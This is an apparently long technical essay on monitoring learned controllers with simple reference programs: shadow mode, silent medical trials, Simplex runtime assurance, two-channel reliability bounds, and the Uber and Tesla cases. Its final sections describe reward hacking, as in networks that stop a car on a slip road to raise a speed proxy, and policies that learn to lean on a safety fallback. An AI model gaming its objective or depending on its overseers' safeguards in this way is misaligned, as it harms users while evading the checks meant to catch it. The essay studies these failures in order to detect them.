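In both GitHub experiments, the new program shadowed the established one until release. Shadowing in this direction can show whether the new program is ready, but the comparison ends when the new program takes over. If retraining changes a network's behavior six months later, there is no second output to compare it with.

To catch drift after release, engineers have to keep the formula running and swap the two systems' roles at release. The network then chooses the insulin doses, and the formula calculates doses that nobody receives. If the disagreement rate changes, the network, the patient or the formula's settings may have changed, and replaying stored inputs can help to show which.

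GitHub advises running an experiment only long enough to gain confidence. That suits code that changes only when someone edits it, since engineers can start a new experiment for each edit. But a network that keeps training or a patient's needs can change without an edit to prompt a new experiment, so the reference implementation has to keep running.

If a team retires the hand-written program and has each new version of a network shadow the previous one, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose each version changes 0.5% of outputs, and the team accepts that as harmless. After ten versions, up to 5% of outputs may differ from the first version's, although no comparison showed more than 0.5%. Comparing every version with the same unchanged reference would reveal the total.

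The disagreement rate may also jump on the day of release, although neither program has changed. Before release, both programs received glucose readings that resulted from the formula's doses. Afterwards, the readings result from the network's doses, and the programs may disagree more often at the new glucose levels. The team therefore needs a new baseline from the first weeks after release, and some labelled outputs from those weeks to check that the network is performing well.

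### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla has used shadow mode in customers' cars. Most public accounts of this come from Tesla's own talks, so the figures in them are company claims.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, first described shadow mode as logging when the Autopilot driving system would have acted and comparing that with what the human driver did. Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI work, gave a different example in 2019, which a forum post titled *Sure about that?* paraphrases. In it, a network predicts that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and a few seconds later another program checks whether it did. This check needs no reference implementation because the car's actual movement shows whether the prediction was right.

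In June 2021 Karpathy described a network that estimates the distance, speed and acceleration of nearby objects from camera images. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), the network ran silently in customers' cars, and Tesla compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Of these, only the radar resembles a reference in the sense used here, and it is a partial one because it measures distance and speed but cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

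Tesla also used disagreements to choose what to train the network on next. Its engineers wrote more than 200 triggers, 221 according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, to select recordings. Some triggers detected contradictions between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected situations people expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof. Tesla then labelled the recordings using larger networks, radar data and human reviewers, retrained the network and sent it out again. The team went through this loop seven times.

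The loop can correct only the mistakes that a trigger picks out. If the cameras and the radar make the same mistake and no engineer has written a trigger for the situation, the loop does not correct it. Karpathy said that automating the triggers would be very hard because a person has to realise that tunnels, for example, are a challenge.

Tesla was removing radar from its cars at the time. Musk had argued on Twitter in April 2021 that vision should be believed over radar when the two disagree, because it is much more precise. Karpathy said the cameras and network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now adding noise. *Tesla Vision*, a set of anonymous notes on the talk, records two of his examples. In one, the radar lost track of a car that braked hard. In the other, the old system of radar and cameras detected a stationary vehicle at 110 metres, whereas the new camera-only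 system began to slow down at 180 metres.

Those examples show that the radar was sometimes wrong, but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to label a random sample of the disagreements, preferably using a third instrument. The radar was also not a fully independent check on the network, because the network's training recordings were labeled partly with radar data.

The transcript *Tesla AI day 2021* describes a weakness that appeared during the removal of radar. When a truck dropped snow in front of the cameras, early versions of the network lost track of the car ahead. Tesla collected similar recordings from its fleet, labelled 10,000 of them within a week and repeated this for about 200 conditions. Radar might have detected a car behind the snow, but cars built without it cannot record a disagreement between radar and vision.

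By 2025 Tesla had replaced its separate perception and planning programs with one network that goes from camera images to steering and acceleration. The company still chose some of its training data by comparing predictions with later events, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by its head of AI. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) explains that the cars also run copies of the networks on two chips that check each other. This protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the network.

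Tesla's evidence of safety comes from driving in which the system was in control. Elluswamy claims that over 10 billion miles the system was twice as safe as manual driving with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39* cites collision rates and tests on fixed routes in six cities to support its case for European approval. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes involving the company's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That count doesn't include the distance driven, so it doesn't give a crash rate. Tesla's comparison with manual driving is also hard to interpret, because drivers choose when to switch the system on.

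### Silent trials in medicine

In what medical researchers call a silent trial, an AI system makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Care continues as before, and the researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. This tests the system on data from the hospital's current equipment and records, which may differ from its training data.

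A hand-written risk score can run beside a network that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Many British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other signs. A total of seven or more calls for an emergency response. The score would make a good reference because staff can work it out by hand and see which signs produced the points.

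The comparison can mislead because clinicians act on the score's alarms but not on the network's. Suppose both systems flag the same 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians respond to the score and prevent half of these cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. The network alone flags another 100 patients. Nobody acts on those alarms, and 30 of the patients deteriorate. The records then show a lower accuracy for the shared alarms (20%) than for the network's separate alarms (30%), even though the shared alarms identified more patients in danger. If the network goes live and the score becomes the shadow, the bias favours the score's separate alarms instead.

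Researchers can reduce this bias by recording which patients received treatment and why. They also need a rule for when to reveal a prediction to clinicians during the trial, since a hidden prediction may be the only warning that a patient is about to die. A silent trial cannot measure whether clinicians would act on the predictions or whether patients would benefit. To measure this, researchers have to show clinicians the predictions, ideally for a random selection of patients.

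### The missing consequences

A steering command changes what a car's cameras see next if the car carries it out, whereas a silent prediction that a patient will deteriorate doesn't change the patient. In shadow mode the car never carries out the system's commands, so the system never has to handle a situation that its own errors created.

Take a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide. It has 0.9 metres of room on either side. Write x for its distance from the centre, b for a small steering error that pushes it sideways every second, and k for the share of x that the system corrects each second. One second later, the distance is

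x′ = (1 − k)x + b

We can compare three networks, each with b equal to 2 centimetres. The first corrects half of the car's distance from the centre each second (k = 0.5), so the car settles 4 centimetres off centre. The second does not correct (k = 0), and the car leaves the lane after 45 seconds. The third steers slightly further away when the car is off centre (k = −0.1), and the car leaves the lane after 18 seconds.

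In shadow mode, a human driver keeps x close to zero. The term with k almost vanishes, and all three networks show the same harmless error of 2 centimetres per second, so a comparator would rate them equally good. Drivers wander a little, and engineers can estimate k from those moments, but a network that corrects well at 20 centimetres may not do so at 60.

The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* describes the same gap in training. Engineers commonly train driving networks on separate recorded moments (open loop), then use them in a closed loop, where each action influences later observations. Small errors can lead a network into situations unlike its training data, where it makes larger ones. Elluswamy warns that a network's open-loop performance may look amazing but "may not translate well to how the car actually drives".

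Other road users make the problem worse. If the shadow system would have braked two seconds before the human driver, the car behind might have stopped safely or run into it. The log contains the earlier braking command but not how the car behind would have responded. Musk's original idea of checking whether Autopilot would have avoided an accident therefore needs more than a log. The earlier braking would also have changed the rest of the drive, so one real difference can produce a long run of flags, which engineers should count as one event.

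Simulation can supply the consequences of actions that a system in shadow mode never takes. *Tesla AI day 2021* calls it "pretty much the only way" to get reliable data when the data depend on the car's actions. Tesla's newer simulator is a neural network that takes past camera images and an action and generates the next images. The driving network then uses those images to choose another action. In one case that Elluswamy describes, an older version of the driving network passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Engineers replayed the scene with a newer version, which kept further away.

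The simulator and the driving network can train on the same data, which Elluswamy presents as an advantage, but gaps in that data could hide failures. If the data lacks cyclists on icy roads, the driving network may handle them badly and the simulator may generate them wrongly, so the network could still pass the test.

Pseudo-simulation is a less demanding compromise. OpenDriveLab's *Autonomous Grand Challenge NAVSIM v2 End to End Driving Challenge* (2025) uses it to test driving systems. It combines real recordings with synthetic camera views generated in advance, and its developers say it captures compounding errors. In the lane example, such a test could place the car 60 centimetres off centre and measure k directly.

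Some consequences appear only when the system acts on real roads, so a cautious team releases it in stages. Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla would release unsupervised driving gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe (Electrek, 2026).

The same problem affects a reference that shadows a released system. Suppose the network keeps a patient at a steady 150 mg/dL while a PID controller with a target of 140 runs as the shadow. The controller keeps a running total of the distances from its target. Because nobody delivers the extra insulin it prescribes, that total grows by 10 at every reading, or 2,880 a day. Its doses keep rising, and so does its disagreement with the network, although neither the patient nor the network has changed. Engineers can prevent this by regularly resetting the total to match the insulin the pump delivered. The basal-bolus formula keeps no such total, so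 it is easier to run as a shadow.

### Computation, privacy and upkeep

Running two programs takes more computing than running one, and it can take more time. Scientist returns the old result only after both programs have finished, so when the new code took eight seconds on a merge, the user who requested it had to wait at least that long. Comparing only a sample of requests reduces the overhead, but a 1% sample takes 100 times as long to collect the same number of comparisons. In a car, the shadow system also has to share a small computer with the system that is driving.

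The logs can contain private information. Tesla's recordings show streets and the people on them, and a silent trial needs medical records. For each merge, GitHub's engineers logged the project's name and identifiers for the two versions, so they could look up the files to investigate a mismatch. This keeps most private content out of the log, but the engineers can't replay a merge if the owner later deletes the project.

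A reference that no longer acts tends to go out of date. While the formula chooses the doses, a wrong carbohydrate ratio soon causes high or low glucose, and somebody corrects it. Once the formula runs only in shadow mode, the same mistake harms nobody and shows up only as extra disagreement, which engineers may blame on the network. Someone also has to update the settings in both systems and write each new feature twice, and the second version brings users no visible benefit.

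People may also stop reading the log. At a disagreement rate of 0.1%, ten million comparisons produce 10,000 flags, too many for a team to examine one by one. GitHub's mismatches came from a handful of causes, so grouping similar flags and investigating one from each group would have covered most of them. Scientist also lets engineers ignore known differences, but each exception can hide a new fault that looks like the old one, so it should have an owner and an expiry date.

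## Handing over to the reference when the two disagree

In shadow mode, an engineer can review a disagreement later in the log. Once a learned system controls a pump or a car, some disagreements need a response within seconds, so people have to choose that response in advance.

### Log it, stop, ask or switch

The mildest response is to log the disagreement and let the learned system continue. That is enough when someone can undo the result later, as with a badly merged file, but not when they can't, as with a dose of insulin.

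Stopping is safer if the machine has somewhere safe to stop. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that worked this way. The two microprocessors in the Airbus A310's slat and flap system were not synchronised, so brief differences were expected, and the system disconnected only if a difference lasted. Backup procedures then let the crew fly on and land safely. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for controlling trains, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

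Both systems had a safe state, in which they stopped doing their job but did no harm, so there was no need to determine which program was right. A stopped train, for example, makes its passengers late but doesn't endanger them. Many machines have no safe state, or have one only for a while. An insulin pump can stop for a few minutes without harm, but glucose climbs if it stays off for hours. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

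Asking a person works when the person has time to answer. A pharmacist can spend a minute on a flagged prescription, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to look up and understand the road. Drivers who rarely have to intervene also tend to stop watching.

The remaining option is to switch to the reference. But if the comparator switches every time the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the machine always does what the reference would have done, to within that tolerance. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no decisions and its reference on 10%. The combined system is then wrong on 10%, so the team gains nothing from training the network. To keep the network's advantage, the team needs a further test that picks out the dangerous disagreements.

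### Switching while the reference can still recover

Sometimes the extra test is easy because anyone can check the output. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives sorting as an example. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any, and a checker then reads through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

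Nobody can check whether a steering command is right when it is issued, because that depends on what happens next. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, asked an easier question instead, which is whether a simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety after it carries out the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without proof that they are right.

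Sha called this design the Simplex architecture. A monitor switches control from an unverified advanced controller to a simple, verified one while the simple one can still recover the system. Sha and colleagues proposed the design in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presented the general principle. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. Engineers now call this and similar methods runtime assurance.

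The switch has to happen while the machine is still in the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo compares waiting until the machine reaches its physical limits to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

Suppose a network is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and it takes 0.5 seconds from the decision to switch until the brakes work. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the car needs a distance of

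d = vt + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch at least 43.3 metres before the obstacle. If it switches at 30 metres, the car has 20 metres left when braking starts and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h.

The monitor also has to look ahead, because it checks the car only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car will have travelled another 2 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, and it will need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore reject the command if the obstacle is less than 46.5 metres away.

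This calculation depends on the assumed braking. On a wet road where the car manages only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop, and if the monitor still switches at 43.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If an engineer assumed a wet road at all times, the simple controller would brake on dry roads for obstacles 77 metres away, including many that the network was about to steer around.

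The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Boeing had decided against several separately written versions of one program for this aircraft, but its flight control software has two controllers of different complexity. The normal controller was new, and the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

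Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt it, it must always run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the engineers have planned for. Even an old, well-tested formula would fail the first condition if it shared memory with a crashing network.

A simple fallback also leaves more development effort for the advanced controller. In the model that Foo summarises, a program of complexity C built with effort E works for a given period with probability e^(−C/E). If the complexity is 1 and the total effort is 10, a single program built with all of the effort works with probability 0.905. If three teams share the effort equally, each program works with probability 0.741, and a majority vote among them with probability 0.833, even if they fail independently. A program one-tenth as complex reaches 0.905 with a tenth of the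 effort, which leaves nine-tenths for the advanced controller. The formula is an assumption, but few engineers would dispute that a simple program takes less effort to get right.

### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, the network can take over again. If it takes over too early, it may cause the same problem and lose control to the reference again, so the machine alternates between the two controllers.

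In *RADICS*, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues studied this with simulated traffic lights on a grid of four junctions. Their simple controller changes the lights on a timer. Their learned controller is a neural network trained on steady traffic of 500 vehicles an hour on each of the eight roads into the grid. In that traffic, it beats the timer by about 10%. When they kept one road at 500 vehicles an hour and cut the others to 100, the network did badly, even though the only change was less traffic.

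The monitor switches from the network to the timer if the average speed falls below 4 m/s. It switches back only when the speed is above 5 m/s and at least 60 seconds have passed. Every ten seconds, the full system also uses recent traffic to simulate the near future, and applies the same two thresholds to the predicted speed. The table gives average speeds in m/s over a run of about 42 minutes, with five minutes of unusual traffic in the middle.

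| | Usual traffic | Unusual traffic | Usual traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Network only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Switching on measured speed | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Switching on measured and predicted speed | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

Over the whole run, the network alone did worse than the timer, and the full system did 5% better than the timer. But during the unusual traffic, the full system was slower than the timer alone, because the timer took over after the network had already caused queues. The version that used only measured speed also kept switching between the network and the timer, since an improvement under the timer did not show whether the network could handle the traffic. The trial was short, and Wheatman and colleagues chose its unusual traffic pattern because the network failed on it, so the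 5% is not an estimate of what a city would gain.

A monitor that reacts to falling speed suits tasks where performance deteriorates gradually. Wheatman and colleagues require that no single decision can cause total failure, and they think this probably rules out self-driving cars. Some older designs avoid switching back and forth by leaving the simple controller in charge until a person resets the system. That is safe, but one false alarm at night can leave the system without the better controller for hours.

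Working out in real time whether a machine can still recover may take too much computing. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict whether a machine could reach an unsafe state within a given time. The dangerous mistake is a missed alarm, so they added a rule that rejects predictions the network is likely to get wrong. In five of six test systems, one version of the rule caught every wrong prediction. The learned monitors were fast, taking between 2 milliseconds and 0.3 seconds in their tests, but using one makes part of the safety argument depend on training again, which the simple controller was supposed to avoid.

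### A network on a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe Simplex systems they built for two real machines. In each, the network and the safety programs share a chip but run in separate software environments, which keep a fault or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the safety programs.

The first machine is a rod that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. The rod falls if control stops, so a controller must always be running. The advanced controller is a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The simple controller multiplies the deviation from upright by fixed weights, so it fully qualifies as a non-learned reference.

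The monitor combines the two angles and their rates of change, written together as x, into one number:

instability index = xᵀPx

Nesti and colleagues chose P, a table of 16 weights, so that the simple controller can recover from every state with an index below 1. These states form a four-dimensional ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 and returns to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the deviation, 0.1 is about a third of the way from upright to the boundary. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching.

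When the researchers pushed the rod, the network's response moved it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the rod back before the network resumed control. Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. The network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to produce an output, including communication, just within the control period of 4 milliseconds. The monitor also checks that a new output has arrived, so it can switch if the network is late.

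Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this guarantee. Their monitor tests the current state without predicting the state that the next command would produce, so in principle one bad command could carry the rod past the point of recovery. They left out this prediction to save computing time and because the ellipsoid is smaller than the true recovery region, and they never saw such a failure.

The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor. A network steers it using distances measured by a lidar, a laser sensor. The simple controller limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as walls or obstacles get closer, and finally stops it, but can't navigate the corridor itself. A person then has to approve the restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds, one cycle of the lidar. In another test, the researchers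 simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The controller capped the speed near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

The corridor is only about two metres wide, and wide safety zones at the sides would have caused many needless stops. The researchers therefore narrowed those zones, reasoning that the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack broke that assumption. Nothing went wrong on that run, but the narrower zones are a weaker safeguard because they depend on the network keeping to its normal speed.

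### When the simple program may be perfect

Engineers also want to know how often the combined system will fail. They cannot multiply the failure rates of the two programs, because separately built programs often fail on the same inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a related multiplication is valid.

The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was only required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

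Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Write p_A for the probability that A fails on a random demand. Write p_B for the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand, and B cannot fail unless it is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B

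= p_A × p_B

The last step works because B's imperfection is a fixed property of the program and doesn't vary between demands. If p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail today. Learning that B had failed today would raise that probability, because it would suggest that today's demand is a hard one. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

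With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This figure averages over uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the pair fails as often as once in 1,000 demands.

The derivation assumes that either system can reach the safe state alone and that the two share almost no machinery. It ignores hardware breakdowns, which engineers can account for separately. "Perfect" means free of dangerous failures in actual operation, so a program can match its specification exactly and still be imperfect if the specification is wrong.

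The assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough, doesn't know p_A or p_B and has to estimate them, and the two estimates may rise and fall together. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the requirements well, with p_A at 0.0002 and p_B at 0.002, or badly, with p_A at 0.0018 and p_B at 0.018. The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

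Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that if such a fault exists, the pair fails on every demand. If C accounts for all the links between the two estimates, the bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of the total now comes from C. Improving both estimates to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵.

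Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, needs no single value for C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

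The bound would also apply if A were a neural network, because the derivation doesn't depend on how A was built. But p_A has to be measured on random demands like those A will face in use, with a reliable way of recognising failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. Showing with 95% confidence that p_A is below 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, and the team has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the network or the distribution of inputs changes.

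Few references are simple enough to be B. A full insulin dosing formula is certain to be wrong for some patient on some day. A rule that blocks insulin when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL might be implemented perfectly, and a mathematical proof could support that claim. But if the sensor reads too high, the rule could still allow insulin when the patient's glucose is below 70, so sensor faults belong in C.

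### Needless switching and ignored alarms

A program that can take over a machine may do so when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat these needless activations separately because their consequences vary so much. A needless warning light wastes a pilot's time, while a needless reactor shutdown is expensive.

In 1997, a monitor's needless activation put American Airlines Flight 903 in greater danger. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. The monitor checked whether the flight data were physically plausible and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty electronics. Because the aircraft really was rolling that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked exactly as specified, so proving that the program matched its specification would not have prevented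 the reset.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that if a needless activation could do serious harm, the monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶ for faults that activate it needlessly. About 10⁻³ may be enough if a false alarm only sends pilots to a checklist.

Designers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between the tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A simpler device monitored the fuel level independently and generated a warning, but the designers had set the aircraft's warning computer to discard that warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect they did this to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely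 in Amsterdam.

### The disabled brakes in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, which has its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, both were disabled whenever Uber's automated system was driving.

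Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking hard for false alarms. At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 metres in that time. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking at a phone.

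The board also reported Volvo's simulations of what its emergency braking might have done, which covered 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h), which is far less dangerous than the actual 39 mph. Volvo ran these simulations itself, and 17 out of 20 is not the probability that Herzberg would have survived, because nobody knows how likely each variation was.

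Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking for two engineering reasons. Its own radar and Volvo's might have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to rank commands from two systems. The second reason is the switching problem again, because the car had a simple, working emergency controller but no part to determine when it should override the advanced one. After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed active during automated driving.

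### Two driving programs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA has a component that chooses between two sets of driving programs. NVIDIA, which supplies the software, says these "stacks" run in parallel. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, and a classical safety stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails".

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving system, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), from the trade website RoboHorizon, gives the clearest public description of how the car chooses a path. It cites Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's work on driving software, as saying that the car takes the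 safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's.

If that description is accurate, this evaluator compares two proposed paths and picks the better one, whereas a Simplex monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge until recovery is at risk. The design therefore depends heavily on the evaluator, because a better path from the classical stack doesn't help if the evaluator rates a dangerous path as safe. Comfort is also an odd criterion for a safety mechanism, unless it is used only to choose between paths that have already passed a safety test.

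NVIDIA does not appear to have published the evaluator's rule or said whether the evaluator is itself a trained network. It also seems to have released no figures on how often the two stacks disagree, how often the classical path is chosen, or how often both paths are bad. "Usually" could mean 60% of the time or 99.9%. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can estimate how much safety the second stack adds.

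The two stacks also share hardware. RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on a single chip, without lidar. A failure of that chip could stop both stacks, and glare on a camera could mislead both if they use its images. A classical program for city driving is also far too complex for anyone to call possibly perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound would not apply to it. The bound might apply to a much smaller part, such as a rule that brakes for a large object straight ahead.

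For now, the driver provides a further check. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, calls the system "level 2 plus", meaning a person has to supervise it. According to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz plan to use the same pair of stacks in a robotaxi version of the S-Class. A level 4 robotaxi has no supervising driver, so the evaluator and the classical stack will have to catch the mistakes that a driver catches in the CLA.

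### Policies that learn to rely on the fallback

A fallback can also change what a network learns. Suppose engineers train a driving policy with an emergency-brake fallback switched on and reward the policy for maintaining speed. The fallback stops the car whenever it gets within 43.3 metres of an obstacle. Because the policy never experiences a collision, it doesn't learn to brake, and if the fallback is switched off, it drives into the first obstacle at 20 m/s.

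In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap, Kerianne Hobbs and a colleague tested whether policies trained with a fallback come to depend on it. They trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum and to dock simulated spacecraft, with several kinds of fallback and without any, then tested the policies with the fallback on and off. A policy that is safe only with the fallback on has come to depend on it.

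Some policies became dependent on the fallback, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a fallback always carries this risk. Dependence was more common with a learning algorithm that uses only the policy's latest behaviour than with one that also reuses older experience. Of the kinds of fallback they tested, a Simplex-style one with a boundary worked out in advance was the least likely to cause dependence.

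The design of the reward mattered more than whether a fallback protected the system during training. The most effective method overall was to train without a fallback and penalise unsafe behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on a real machine, which must stay safe throughout, the best method was to keep the fallback on and penalise the policy each time the fallback intervened. The penalty trains the policy to avoid situations in which the fallback would have to intervene.

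These were small simulated tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often a policy for city traffic would come to depend on its fallback. They do show that a good safety record with the fallback on is not evidence about the policy itself. The same problem can affect p_A in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which is the failure rate of the complex system alone. If engineers measure p_A with the fallback on, they count the fallback's successes as the network's, then credit the fallback again when they multiply by p_B.

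Teams can check whether the policy depends on the fallback by running it in a simulator with the fallback off, and by logging every intervention during deployment. If interventions become more frequent after retraining while there are still no accidents, the policy may have learned to rely on the fallback in hard cases.

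## Detecting a wrong objective rather than a wrong answer

A Simplex monitor switches control to a simple controller when the machine is about to leave the region from which that controller can recover. A policy with a wrong objective may never go near that boundary. An insulin policy that saves money by dosing slightly too low can harm a patient for years without any single dose looking dangerous. To catch such a policy, a monitor has to find a pattern in its behaviour, and people then have to judge whether the pattern is bad.

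### Comparing unknown policies with a trusted one

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, and in five cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In one of these, a network drives a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merge, which slows the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road. This raises the average speed, because the motorway has far more cars than the slip road, but the stopped car never finishes its commute. The change came suddenly at a certain network size, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

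The researchers then set a task in which a detector must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The detector also receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible. One of the researchers labelled the policies in advance by comparing their true rewards, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 74.

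The trusted policies were small or medium-sized neural networks, not hand-written policies, and the smallest had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues chose them because networks of that size had earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking. They were probably acceptable only because they were too weak to exploit the proxy reward.

The detector runs the unknown policy in a simulator. At regular steps it gives the trusted policy the situation that the unknown policy has reached, and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each possible action. The trusted policy is therefore in shadow mode. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the two probabilities of action i, and mᵢ for their average. Pan and colleagues used two distances:

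Jensen–Shannon = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Hellinger = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances are both zero when the policies assign identical probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon distance can reach 0.69 and the Hellinger distance 1. Suppose that on one day of a simulated pandemic the trusted policy gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to tightening, loosening and keeping the current restrictions, and the unknown policy gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The Jensen–Shannon distance is then 0.16 and the Hellinger distance 0.17. The detector scores a whole run for anomaly by taking either the mean of its daily distances or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

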